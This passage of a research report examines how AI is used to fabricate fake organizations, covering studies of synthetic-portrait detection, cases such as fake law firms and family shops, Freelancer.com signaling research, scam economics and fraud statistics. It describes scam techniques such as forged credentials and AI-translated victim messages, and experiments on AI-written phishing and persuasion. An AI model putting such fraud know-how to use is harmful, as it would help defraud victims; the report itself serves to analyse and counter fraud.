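This is stronger evidence about attention than about fraud. Participants who knew that Alex had used AI described Alex as lazy and insincere, and plenty of honest people use chatbots. Someone who doesn't wonder whether AI wrote an email might still suspect the sender of fraud. The emails were also imaginary, and the answers date from November 2024, so people may have grown warier since. But the results suggest that knowing a tool is common doesn't make people think of it when they read a particular message.

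### From single items to a whole website

Ivory and colleagues warn that laboratory tests may overstate how well people detect fakes in everyday life, because the instructions make participants suspicious. Even so, participants in their study leaned toward answering "real." The researchers link this to truth-default theory, which holds that people assume information is authentic until something gives them reason to doubt it. A well-made fake website may never give visitors such a reason.

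Experiments can also make the task harder than it is on a website, because participants see items one at a time rather than many at once. Whether seeing more items helps depends on the viewer's accuracy. If a viewer judged each of eight portraits on a team page independently, with the accuracy of Kim and Kim's participants, she would suspect roughly seven of them if they were synthetic and one if they were real, so the fake page would stand out. Kramer and colleagues estimate that a typical viewer in their test had a 20 percent chance of spotting a synthetic face and a 62 percent chance of recognizing a real one. At those rates, she would suspect one or two of the synthetic portraits and three of the real ones, so the real page would look more suspicious than the fake one.

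Visitors don't judge each portrait independently. A portrait, a biography that fits it and a testimonial that names the same person may make one another more believable. The experiments on faces, reviews and voices can't measure this effect because participants judged each item alone. Schmitt and colleagues tested a whole invented company but did not ask visitors whether they thought it was real. Detection rates for single items therefore can't be used to calculate the share of people who would recognize that an organization is fake.

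### Detectors and labels

Software has recently become better than people at spotting synthetic portraits, at least on one test. Kim and colleagues gave 19 general-purpose AI models the portraits from the earlier human study. The best models they tested in June 2026 scored about 87 percent, about the same as people in their twenties and thirties. A month later, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8 percent. It identified about 87 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of the real photographs.

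Anthropic's claude-fable-5 flagged all 132 fakes but also 22.7 percent of the real photographs. A web host that used a detector with that false-positive rate and rejected any site with a flagged portrait would turn away nearly nine in ten honest firms that showed eight real employees. This assumes the errors are independent.

The models were also inconsistent. Each one saw four labelled examples before the test, and when the researchers repeated the test with different examples, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once. Some of that was random variation between runs. The fakes dated from July 2025, and *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) covers newer generators such as GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Detectors trained only to spot AI-generated images tend to lose accuracy on edited images and on images from unfamiliar generators.

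Labels disclosing AI use would remove the guesswork only if everyone applied them. In an experiment described in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, people found a fictitious company's apology for a data breach less sincere when the company disclosed that ChatGPT had helped write it. This gives honest firms some reason to omit the label, and fraudsters a stronger reason. If labels became common, people might also assume that an unlabelled portrait is a photograph of a real person.

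Even a perfect detector would show only whether software made a picture or a text. An honest firm may use AI to write its sales copy or make a portrait, and some real businesses list staff who don't exist. Fraudsters can still use photographs of real people, as in the Madbird case, and a perfect detector of synthetic faces would not flag those.

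## Reports of organizations fabricated with AI

Since 2022, journalists, security companies and AI developers have described many fake organizations built with the help of AI. The evidence of AI use varies. An AI developer can read what fraudsters typed into its model. Outsiders have to look for traces the fraudsters left, ask an expert about the pictures, or assume that nobody would have made so many websites by hand.

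Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that the operators of more than 200 websites built to earn advertising money left their instructions to a language model in the sites' code. The instructions included a request for photographs that looked as if someone had casually taken them on a phone. Such clear evidence of AI use is rare for fakes that ask visitors for money or personal information.

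### Law firms

In March 2024 Ernie Smith, who publishes the website Tedium, received a copyright notice from a law firm called Commonwealth Legal over a picture of a key fob that he had taken from Unsplash, a library of free photographs. The sender gave Smith five business days to add a link to Tech4Gods, a gadget review site, or the firm would "activate" a case against him. The sender did not ask for money and told him that removing the picture would not end the matter. Search engines tend to rank a site higher when respected sites link to it, so a link from Tedium would probably have helped Tech4Gods.

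The firm did not exist, but its website had portraits and biographies of 12 lawyers, a picture of an office building, a street address, two telephone numbers and a copyright date of 2018. The technology news site 404 Media found that both numbers were dead and that the firm's "fourth floor" office was in a one-storey building. Ars Technica's *Fake AI law firms are sending fake DMCA threats* (2024) adds that the domain dated from 1 March 2024, only weeks before the notice, and that one lawyer supposedly handled both copyright work and serious criminal cases, an odd pairing.

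A company that makes detection software told 404 Media that all the lawyers' faces were probably synthetic. Reverse image searches led only to a site that had offered generated portraits. Ars Technica suspected that AI had also written the biographies, but nobody showed that it had. The owner of Tech4Gods said he had bought links in the past but had nothing to do with the notice, and he wondered whether a link builder he had dismissed was responsible. Smith never added the link and lost only the time he spent investigating.

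Other fake law firms target people who have already lost money to fraud and offer to recover it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such operation, which the company named False Witness. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users had created material for at least six invented law firms. The users also posed as real lawyers and as the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI unit to which Americans report online fraud.

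The firms' websites sent visitors to Telegram and other messaging apps. There the supposed lawyers claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work, and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then asked for deposits, consultation fees, or a 15 percent "service fee" before handing over the funds they claimed to have recovered. Their portraits came from social media or image generators, and the same lawyer sometimes appeared at several firms.

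OpenAI could see that the fraudsters used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. Some also had it make attorney registration records, a New York State Bar Association membership card, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. The fraudsters' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

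The FBI had warned about fictitious law firms in August 2025, without mentioning AI. In some cases the "lawyers" knew the dates and exact amounts of a victim's earlier transfers, which they could not have got from an AI model. They sometimes sent the victim to the website of a fake foreign bank, where the recovered money was supposedly waiting. The FBI advised people to ask for a video call, or for documents or a photograph of the lawyer's licence. The forged membership card in False Witness shows that such a photograph, like Wirecard's bank statements, can be forged and so does not prove that a lawyer is licensed. OpenAI found no evidence that any state bar had licensed the six firms, and a victim could have found this out by asking the bar.

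A fake firm can also make another forgery more convincing. In *Impersonation of the Federal Trade Commission and Unauthorized Use of its Logo* (2025), a letter to a domain registrar, the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, complained about a copy of its fraud-reporting site. The copy had pictures of an apparently fake law firm that supposedly worked with the agency.

### The Sygnia network

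The security company Sygnia found a much larger set of fake legal sites after a major law firm discovered several websites using its name, branding and staff. Salivio (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers global law firm recovery scam network*, describes how Sygnia linked those websites to more than 150 domains by comparing layouts, wording and contact details. Some of the sites cloned those of real firms. Others used an invented brand, and the operators mentioned well-known law firms only after the conversation had moved to WhatsApp.

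The operators tried to hide the connections between the sites by spreading them across several hosting companies and registrars, giving each its own security certificate, and varying the pictures and text. Taking down one site therefore had little effect on the others.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose Network of 150 Cloned Law Firm Websites* calls the campaign "AI-powered" but gives only general support for this. Amir Sadon, a research director at Sygnia, said that AI and automation make it easier to create convincing sites quickly and in large numbers. That explains why someone might have used AI but does not establish that they did. Most of the sites had a well-designed main page and at most one or two others, and some of the menus did not work, so someone could have made them with an ordinary web template.

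One of the network's phone numbers had appeared in scams over eight years, so part of the operation may be older than ChatGPT. Sygnia treats this only as a hint, because phone numbers change owners.

Nobody knows what victims lost. The operators told Sygnia's researchers on WhatsApp that nobody would have to pay until the money was recovered, the same promise that False Witness's lawyers made. Sadon suspected that the operators wanted personal information they could exploit. The operators may also break the promise later, as the people behind False Witness did.

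### Small family shops

Many fake shops try to look small, unlike fake law firms, which try to look established and official. The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* investigated C'est La Vie, a jewellery website with pictures of a smiling couple called Eileen and Patrick, who had supposedly run a shop in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter for 29 years. In later advertisements, Patrick had died and Eileen was closing the business with an 80 percent discount. Customers complained of receiving "lumps of resin" and "plastic junk", and the returns address was in China.

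The BBC also looked at Mabel & Daisy, a clothes shop supposedly run by a mother and daughter from Bristol but with an address in Hong Kong. One customer, Justyne Gough, paid £40 for a dress that looked nothing like the picture. The shop wanted another £20 to take it back, and she eventually got a £20 refund.

Mark Lee, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, thought the pictures of Eileen and Patrick looked too perfect and staged to be real. His opinion is informed, but people often misjudge synthetic portraits, and a photographer can also stage a picture. The evidence against Mabel and Daisy was firmer. Which?'s *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping* reports that a reverse image search found the same picture of the founders on five other shops' websites, under different names. This disproved the founders' story whether or not AI had made the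 picture. The search worked only because the operators had reused the picture.

In the United States, *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), an ABC News report, identified dozens of similar retailers. Denny Svehla, a musician in Illinois, bought caps from a craftsman who said he was retiring after 53 years. Svehla, who had been in business for about 50 years, felt sorry for the man and added a tip. He became suspicious when he saw that the "handmade" caps were coming from mainland China.

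At least three cap shops, named after George, Henry and Walter, told much the same story. A representative of George's Caps did not say whether George existed but defended the quality of foreign-made goods. Another company, Aluné, claimed to be closing its New York lamp shop after two decades. Reporters who went to its address, between Chanel and Versace, found no sign that it had ever been there. They also found four videos in which different middle-aged men recited the same script, apparently in the same garage. Experts and detection software classified both the videos of craftspeople and Aluné's advertisements as AI-generated.

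These shops usually send something, so customers lose the difference between what they paid and what the goods are worth, plus the cost of any return. The invented owner gives customers a reason to pay more, and sympathy may make them less likely to ask questions. With so little at stake, few people would check the shop first. In Fearon's model, cheaper forgery leads most directly to more fraud in cases like this.

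An invented company can harm a real business with the same name, which is an exception to Eric Lawrence's point that an invented company harms no existing business. In the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, Deanna Newman, a jeweller in Ontario, says her business shared the name C'est la vie with an invented one. Strangers demanded refunds from her for about a month, and some sent condolences on the death of her husband. She posted a video to show that she was a real person and redesigned her website. She thought people were visiting the site and leaving without buying because they had heard of a scam with a similar name. Her experience illustrates the trustworthiness recognition problem, since a forger can now generate a video like hers.

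### Escrow companies and literary agents

The fake car-transport company in *Attack Techniques* took far more from each victim than the shops did. Fraudsters advertise nonexistent cars on the classifieds site Craigslist and tell an interested buyer that the seller has chosen the company to hold the payment in escrow until the car arrives. The buyer wires thousands of dollars and receives a tracking number for a delivery that never comes. Because escrow is meant to protect buyers from dishonest sellers, this fraud catches people who are trying to be careful.

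Lawrence found more copies of the site by searching for an oddly worded sentence they shared. On one copy, the general manager had a different name, and the same group of employees appeared with a different logo on their shirts. He identified the one AI-generated photograph by its filename, which began with "ai-generated".

AI contributed little to this vehicle escrow scam, a type of fraud that already worked well. The FTC had warned about such scams by 2019, and in 2021 a court sentenced an Ohio man to 14 years in prison for stealing more than $10 million through them. Lawrence found a new version of the site in September 2025, and it still used mostly stock photographs.

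Fake literary agencies mix invented staff with stolen identities. Writer Beware's *The Latest Fake Literary Agencies* (2024) describes one, Elite Scout Society, whose agents supposedly had years of experience but did not turn up in any search. One had the name of a real agent, Jim McCarthy, beside a portrait with deformed hands, a common flaw in AI images at the time. An author who searched for McCarthy would have found the real agent's career. Another of the society's agents was also listed at an agency that sent authors fake offers from publishers and asked for large upfront fees.

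### Employers, investment groups and a dating agency

In April 2025 the security company Silent Push reported that North Korean hackers had created fake employers to attract cryptocurrency developers. Two of these, BlockNovas in New Mexico and Softglide in New York, were registered companies, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean crypto-theft campaign targeted developers using fake firms, security firm says*. The hackers used AI-generated portraits and stolen photographs for their supposed employees, as ForkLog reports. During the interview process, applicants downloaded malware disguised as application tools, which could steal their data and control their computers.

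BlockNovas's registered address was an empty lot in South Carolina, according to TokenPost, and the FBI later seized the company's web domain. The registration was genuine, as at Madbird, but the address would have given an applicant good reason to stop.

Investment fraudsters fake people, documents and activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose members invented investment experts and used ChatGPT to make a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. They also generated images of passports and share purchase confirmations. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp. Messages between the fraudsters mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

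In another case that OpenAI investigated, fraudsters used its models to write text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups with names similar to a real investment firm's. A newcomer would soon see half a dozen accounts chatting. One person can make a text chat look busy by running a few accounts, whereas Madbird had needed real recruits to make its meetings look busy.

OpenAI's February 2026 report also covers Klub Romantis, a fake dating agency that advertised to young men in Indonesia. The fraudsters used ChatGPT to make its logo and write its advertisements, and they used an AI chatbot as its receptionist. Customers then moved to a supposed dating platform, where AI-written announcements congratulated fictitious clients on their prizes. Human workers, with ChatGPT's help, pressed each customer for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds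 of people a month. The fraudsters' messages suggest that it took thousands of dollars a day.

Some people use fake companies to seek information or influence. Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly based in Hong Kong, had a team page and matching LinkedIn profiles. Users whom OpenAI believes were in mainland China had ChatGPT draft emails from the company's purported employees to American state officials and policy analysts. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong usually write traditional ones.

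### Invented publicists at a real agency

In July 2026 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré received an email asking for coverage of a wellness app from June Barton, a publicist at a firm called VectorGuideHQ. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) explains how she discovered that Barton did not exist. When she opened Barton's portrait at full size, she saw the watermark of a website that generates faces. VectorGuideHQ's web address led to Movchan Agency, a public relations firm in Britain.

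Nadya Movchan, the founder of a PR agency, confirmed that 15 names in the agency's emails to reporters were invented, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). Some of the emails had led to press coverage. Clients said they knew nothing about the practice.

Movchan was otherwise an ordinary business. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that its writer had received many legitimate pitches from the agency over the years and had published interviews with its clients. Nadya Movchan told Harrison Dupré that the agency had run into trouble with its email reputation a few months earlier and had bought ready-made mailboxes as a stopgap. She said the vendor supplied the names and pictures, which would mean the agency did not have to invent the publicists itself. But journalists later found pitches from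 the fake publicists dating back to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a problem that began a few months before.

Nobody seems to have paid for a product that did not exist, but Tech.eu points out that journalists have no real person to hold responsible when an invented publicist sends them a misleading pitch.

Generated portraits can also replace stolen ones after someone complains. Tax Policy Associates (2023), a British think tank, reported that employees of another public relations firm, Mogul Press, had fake profiles with other people's photographs. The firm's chief executive asked the think tank to remove the article and later threatened to sue for libel. He also said he would tell his team to use only AI-generated pictures instead of pictures of real people. That would be fairer to the people in the photographs, but clients would be just as misled, and the fakes would be harder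 to find with an image search.

### Why a fake portrait is weak proof of fraud

Other working businesses had used synthetic staff photos years earlier. *That company's 'About Us' page may be full of fake pictures*, by Hogg and Ratliff, summarizes a 2022 investigation by the journalist Evan Ratliff. In the staff photos of takeIELTS, an Austrian company that prepares people for an English test, he noticed one employee wearing a single earring and another who had shaved one side of his face more closely than the other. The owner, Lukas, admitted that the pictures were fake and said they conveyed "the right message that it's a big company working with professionals". The company also had plenty of good reviews that seemed to come from real customers. When Ratliff looked again months later, Lukas had removed the fake faces and renamed the company.

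Ratliff also examined Informa Systems, where only one employee appeared to be real. The portrait of its supposed marketing chief, Roger Tendul, appeared on 30 other websites. PetaPixel's *Companies Are Faking 'Staff' Portraits of People Who Don't Exist* notes that the company had reportedly sold training materials to the police department in Austin, Texas. If so, even a public body with professional buyers had bought from a company whose staff page was apparently mostly fictitious.

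Salespeople can also be fabricated with AI. In December 2021, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Stanford, received a LinkedIn message from Keenan Ramsey, who claimed to work for the software company RingCentral. DiResta noticed that Ramsey's profile photo had a missing earring and hair that faded into the background. In *This salesperson does not exist*, Goldstein and DiResta (2022) later documented 1,003 profiles with apparently synthetic faces, which together listed at least 63 current employers.

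NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022) followed up on the profiles. Reporters asked 28 universities about the supposed graduates, and none of the 21 that replied had any record of them. RingCentral blamed an outside marketing company. The owner of a small business in Texas said he knew his marketers were creating profiles but assumed the people in them were real. Once a customer showed interest, a human salesperson took over. NPR found no illegal activity. One marketing company openly charged $300 a month for an "AI-generated avatar".

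takeIELTS was not fully legitimate in the sense used here, because the people it named did not run it, but its customers apparently got the teaching they paid for. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar companies are frauds, and that half of the frauds and 5 percent of the other 980 companies show synthetic portraits of staff. Then 59 companies show synthetic portraits, and ten of them are frauds. A visitor who recognizes a synthetic face should raise her estimate of fraud from 2 percent to about 17 percent. That is a good reason to check further, but if she called every such company a fraud, she would be wrong about five times out of six. She would also miss the ten frauds that used stock photographs, stolen photographs or no photographs.

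These proportions are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The real ones may also change as businesses start to use AI openly. Ratliff told Scientific American that he has since founded HurumoAI, a company in which every other founder and employee is an AI agent.

### How common the fakes are and what AI adds

These cases show that people use AI to fabricate organizations and, in some detail, how they do it, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Techdirt's *AI-Powered Fake Copyright Trolling Threat Letters Really Just An SEO Scam* (2024) observes that Commonwealth Legal made the news only because Smith knew enough to see through it. A blogger who simply added the link would probably never have learned that the firm was fake.

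The known cases also overrepresent careless forgers. Investigators relied on a watermark, a filename, deformed hands and a reused picture, all of which a more careful forger would have removed. AI developers can catch some careful forgers because they see the prompts, but only if the forgers use those developers' models.

Even a large count may not show how common fabricated organizations are. Goldstein and DiResta stopped at 1,003 profiles because they had enough to prove that the problem existed, though they were still finding more. LinkedIn removed over 15 million fake accounts in the first half of 2021. McCarty Carino (2026) cites the security company Netcraft's count of 100,000 AI-generated websites, but those sites impersonated nearly 200 known brands, so the figure leaves out invented organizations.

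The table compares the evidence for AI with what victims are known to have lost.

| Case | Best evidence of AI use | Reported loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Legal | Detection company's opinion of the portraits | None in Smith's case | The target investigated |
| False Witness | Prompts and outputs | Thousands of dollars for some victims, unverified | OpenAI's investigation; the FBI and a law firm had issued alerts |
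| Sygnia network | None specific; presumed from speed and scale | Unknown | A law firm found copies of itself |
| Family shops | Opinions of experts and detection software | £20 for Justyne Gough, after a partial refund | Customers' complaints and reporters' checks |
| Car escrow sites | One image's filename | Thousands of dollars per buyer | A complaint to Microsoft |
| Movchan's publicists | Watermark on a portrait | No customer losses reported | A journalist looked up the sender |

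OpenAI has the best evidence of AI use but can't confirm the losses. Reporters confirmed some losses by speaking to customers, and relied on experts to judge whether the pictures were made with AI. Individual losses can be much larger when the victims are companies. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* describes a case in which the accused allegedly impersonated executives and lawyers.

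No case shows what would have happened without AI. OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content did not seem to be decisive on its own in the scams and influence campaigns it studied. It thought targeted advertisements had done much to bring customers to Klub Romantis. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the model these fraudsters used. But the history of escrow fraud also suggests that a convincing fake company does not require AI.

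AI may have made more difference to the conversations than to the websites. The people behind False Witness could have copied portraits from social media, and sometimes did. Without a model, workers in Cambodia would have found it much harder to write to Americans all day in the style of an American lawyer. They used ChatGPT most often for translation.

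## Market and crime data on what cheap forgery changes

Freelancer.com, a website for short remote jobs, provides the best measurements of what happens across a whole market when one of its cues becomes very easy to produce. Reports of individual frauds can't show this. Workers on the site, who aren't necessarily committing fraud, compete by naming a price and sending a brief written proposal. Language models have made those proposals nearly effortless to write.

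### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score workers' proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well each proposal fitted the job, for example whether the worker had read the details and understood the task. A proposal that nearly matched another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

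Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who tailored their proposals to the job were more likely to get it. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average winning bid was $113.

Employers had good reason to value tailoring. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and this held when the researchers compared applications by the same worker. Workers who spent longer were also more likely to do the job well once hired. The average worker took only about a minute and a half to read the job post and write the proposal. So a cue can be informative even if it takes little time to produce, as long as people who would do the job badly are less willing to spend that time.

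By the spring of 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and the value of an extra standard deviation in score had fallen from $26 to about $15. The drop per point was proportionally larger, from about $9 before ChatGPT to about $3 afterwards, because scores had also become more spread out. Scores no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the ones that took longer to write scored lower.

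### The model behind the 19 percent estimate

Galdin and Silbert then asked who would get the work if proposals said nothing about ability. In their model, which builds on Spence's, employers can't see a worker's ability or cost of doing the job. Workers choose how much to bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. That effort is easier for able workers, so their proposals are usually better tailored. An employer guesses each worker's ability from the bid, the proposal and the worker's record, then hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

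The researchers fitted this model to data from before ChatGPT. The data showed how much a lower bid or a longer time spent writing improved a worker's chances. From that, they could work backwards to the ability and costs that would make each worker's choices sensible. They estimated that:

- employers would pay about $52 for one standard deviation more ability;
- the correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55;
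- a worker's record and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability;
- abler workers tended to have slightly higher costs, and so needed higher pay.

Finally, they removed the proposals from the model and calculated who would get the jobs. Able workers could no longer show they were worth more, so they lost jobs to cheaper workers. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. The lower pay made up for the weaker workers and left employers very slightly better off, so the able workers bore most of the harm.

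These percentages come from a simulation in which proposals carry no information, but in 2024 real employers still paid something for tailored proposals. The simulation also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making workers more productive, so it doesn't measure how hiring on the site actually changed.

### Employers turn to work histories

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what changed after Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Workers on the more expensive membership plans could press a button to get a proposal tailored to the job, and employers could not see who had used the tool. The researchers analyzed 5.8 million bids over eight months for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post.

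Using the tool made proposals more tailored by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored gained the most, which narrowed the gap between them and better writers.

The correlation between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, fell by 52 percent, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. Tailoring lost value even in proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which proposals those were. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. OpenAI released GPT-4 only a month before the tool came out, so the tool may not account for the whole drop.

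Employers began to rely more on work histories. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, rose by 22 percent. This shift favours established workers over newcomers. Work histories may also be a poor substitute for proposals if Galdin and Silbert are right that visible records reveal little about ability.

Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion in the five months after the launch. The lost information may have mattered less than the simulation implies, or five months may have been too short to see the damage. Most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but when a worker spent longer than usual revising one, the chance of an offer still went up.

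### What carries over to organizations

Two of these findings probably apply to companies and charities as well. When a cue becomes easy to forge, people stop trusting it even from those who earned it, so honest firms struggle to show that they are trustworthy. People then look for something harder to forge, such as an independent record. A new charity without one is in much the same position as a freelancer with no reviews.

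Savers choosing a broker probably won't adjust as quickly as employers on Freelancer.com did. Those employers can learn from repeated hiring, as in Spence's model, and the site ranks applicants by reputation and handles the payments. Savers have none of these advantages. They also stand to lose more, because a fake broker takes everything, whereas even a weak programmer usually delivers something.

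The dollar figures don't apply to company websites. A tailored proposal shows that a worker put effort into a particular job. A website is the same for every visitor, so it never showed this kind of effort.

### A fraud's accounts

A fraudster who runs a fake organization has to build a front, which includes the website, portraits and documents, and buy advertisements or lists of phone numbers to reach victims. Persuading victims takes staff, and according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), many cryptocurrency investment scams in Southeast Asia use trafficked people as forced labour. The fraudster also has to avoid capture and collect the money through bank accounts in other people's names or launderers who take a share.

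Nobody has published a full set of accounts for such a fraud, so the figures in this table are made up. In both frauds, the front costs £6,000 and launderers take 20 percent of the money that comes in.

| | Fake shop | Fake investment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Building the front | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Reaching victims | £1,500 | £150,000 |
| Talking them round | £200 | £200,000 |
| Collecting the money | £1,800 | £120,000 |
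| Avoiding capture | £500 | £24,000 |
| Total cost | £10,000 | £500,000 |
| Takings | £9,000 | £600,000 |
| Profit | −£1,000 | £100,000 |
| Profit if the front costs £100 | £4,900 | £105,900 |

Cheap forgery makes the shop scam profitable when it would otherwise lose money. The investment firm was already profitable, and its profit rises by only 6 percent. Halving what it spends on conversation would add another £100,000 to its profit.

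A cheap front also shortens the time a fraud must last to make a profit. If the shop's takings come from 300 orders of £30 and its other costs are proportional to the number of orders, each order leaves about £16.67 to pay for the front. The shop needs 360 orders to recover £6,000 but only six to recover £100. If a web host removes the site after 150 orders, the owner of the expensive front loses £3,500, while the owner of the cheap one has made £2,400 and can put up another the same day. Taking sites down therefore deters much less fraud than it used to.

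The few real prices on record suggest that the front is a small expense in a large fraud. HyperVerse paid its fake chief executive $5,000, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of investors' estimated losses. The West Middlesex spent far more on commissions and advertising than on its stand-in directors.

### Why some scams look crude

Many scams are obviously scams because a convincing front would draw too many replies from people who never pay, as Cormac Herley explained in a 2012 paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes time, and most people who reply will back out before they pay. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later. The few who still reply are the most likely to send money, so the scammer wastes less time.

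Suppose a crude email brings 100 replies, and six of those people eventually pay £2,000 each. A polished email brings 1,000 replies, and ten people eventually pay the same amount.

| | Crude email | Polished email |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | £12,000 | £20,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs £25 | £9,500 | −£5,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs £1 | £11,900 | £19,000 |

With human staff, the polished email loses money because it attracts so many wary people. It becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about £9. On this argument, automated conversation would tempt such scammers to look respectable because it makes wary people worth talking to, while cheap fronts alone would not have done so.

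Herley's argument matters most for frauds that require a lot of talking. The number of payments each victim makes is a rough guide to which frauds those are. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average in 2025, victims of investment scams nearly four, and buyers of goods that never arrived about 1.5. A fake shop can take an order without any conversation, so it gains nothing by looking crude.

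The theory may also give scammers too much credit, since some may simply write badly. And a wary person may report the scammer to the regulator, which would do the scammer more harm than wasting their time.

### Experiments with automated persuasion

The scam workers interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* spent most of their time on routine conversation. The paper also reports a week-long experiment in which participants exchanged messages with either a human or a language model, without knowing which. Participants trusted the model more, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. This is the most direct evidence that a machine could take over the conversation. But agreeing to a request in an experiment is much easier than handing over one's savings, and real scams of this kind can last for months.

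In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself got 54 percent of recipients to click a link, the same rate as emails by human experts, while generic emails got 12 percent. The researchers estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but this depends on how many clicks lead to a theft, which the experiment could not show.

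Neither experiment included the cost of collecting the money. Based on its accounts, the fake investment firm would triple its profit if conversation cost nothing, but launderers would still take £120,000.

### What the official figures show

Fraud losses have risen, as might be expected if AI has made fraud cheaper. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The FTC's total rose from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. In Britain, losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 19 percent to £576 million, slightly below the 2021 peak.

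The table gives reported losses for the types of fraud most likely to involve a fake organization or a fake official.

| Type of fraud | Reported to | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | FBI | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn |
| Investment | UK Finance | £108m | £158m | £221m |
| Shopping | FBI | $310m | $785m | $503m |
| Shopping | UK Finance | £86m | £99m | £118m |
| Employment | FBI | $70m | $264m | $363m |
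| Posing as government | FBI | $394m | $406m | $798m |
| Posing as police or bank staff | UK Finance | £79m | £68m | £56m |
| Posing as a company's chief executive | UK Finance | £11.6m | £11.9m | £5.6m |

The FBI's shopping figures also include sellers whose customers never paid them. UK Finance has no separate category for fake jobs.

The FTC's figures show similar growth. Americans reported losing $7.9 billion to investment scams in 2025. They lost $3.5 billion to impostors, nearly three times as much as five years earlier, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Reports Imposter Scam Losses Hit $3.5 Billion in 2025*. In *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*, Agostino (2026) attributes $1 billion of that to people posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to people posing as government. Losses to fake jobs and employment agencies rose from $90 million in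 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to the FTC. The FBI recorded only about half as much employment fraud that year. Victims can report to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

Investment fraud rose in both America and Britain, but impersonation and shopping fraud rose in one country and fell in the other. Losses to people posing as government nearly doubled in America in 2025, while losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 18 percent in Britain. Losses to shopping fraud rose by a fifth in Britain and fell by more than a third in America. Fraudsters can use the same AI models against either country, so AI alone can't explain these differences. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment helped to reduce bank and police impersonation.

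### Comparing frauds that need a front with those that don't

A fake investment firm needs a convincing organization, while a romance scammer can manage with one invented person. If easily forged organizations were driving the growth in fraud, losses to investment fraud should have grown faster than losses to romance fraud. They did in Britain, where investment fraud losses rose by 105 percent between 2023 and 2025 and romance fraud losses rose by 7 percent.

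But investment losses were unusually low in 2023. They had fallen by more than a third since 2021, even though ChatGPT and popular image generators appeared during that time. With 2021 as the baseline, investment losses rose by 29 percent and romance losses by 27 percent, so nearly all of the difference disappears. Romance scams are also not a clean comparison group, because AI helps those scammers with photographs and messages.

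### What "AI related" means

The FBI's report for 2025 includes its first section on AI. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all reported losses. AI-related complaints made up 7 percent of losses from investment fraud, but less than 1 percent of losses from shopping fraud and from government impersonation.

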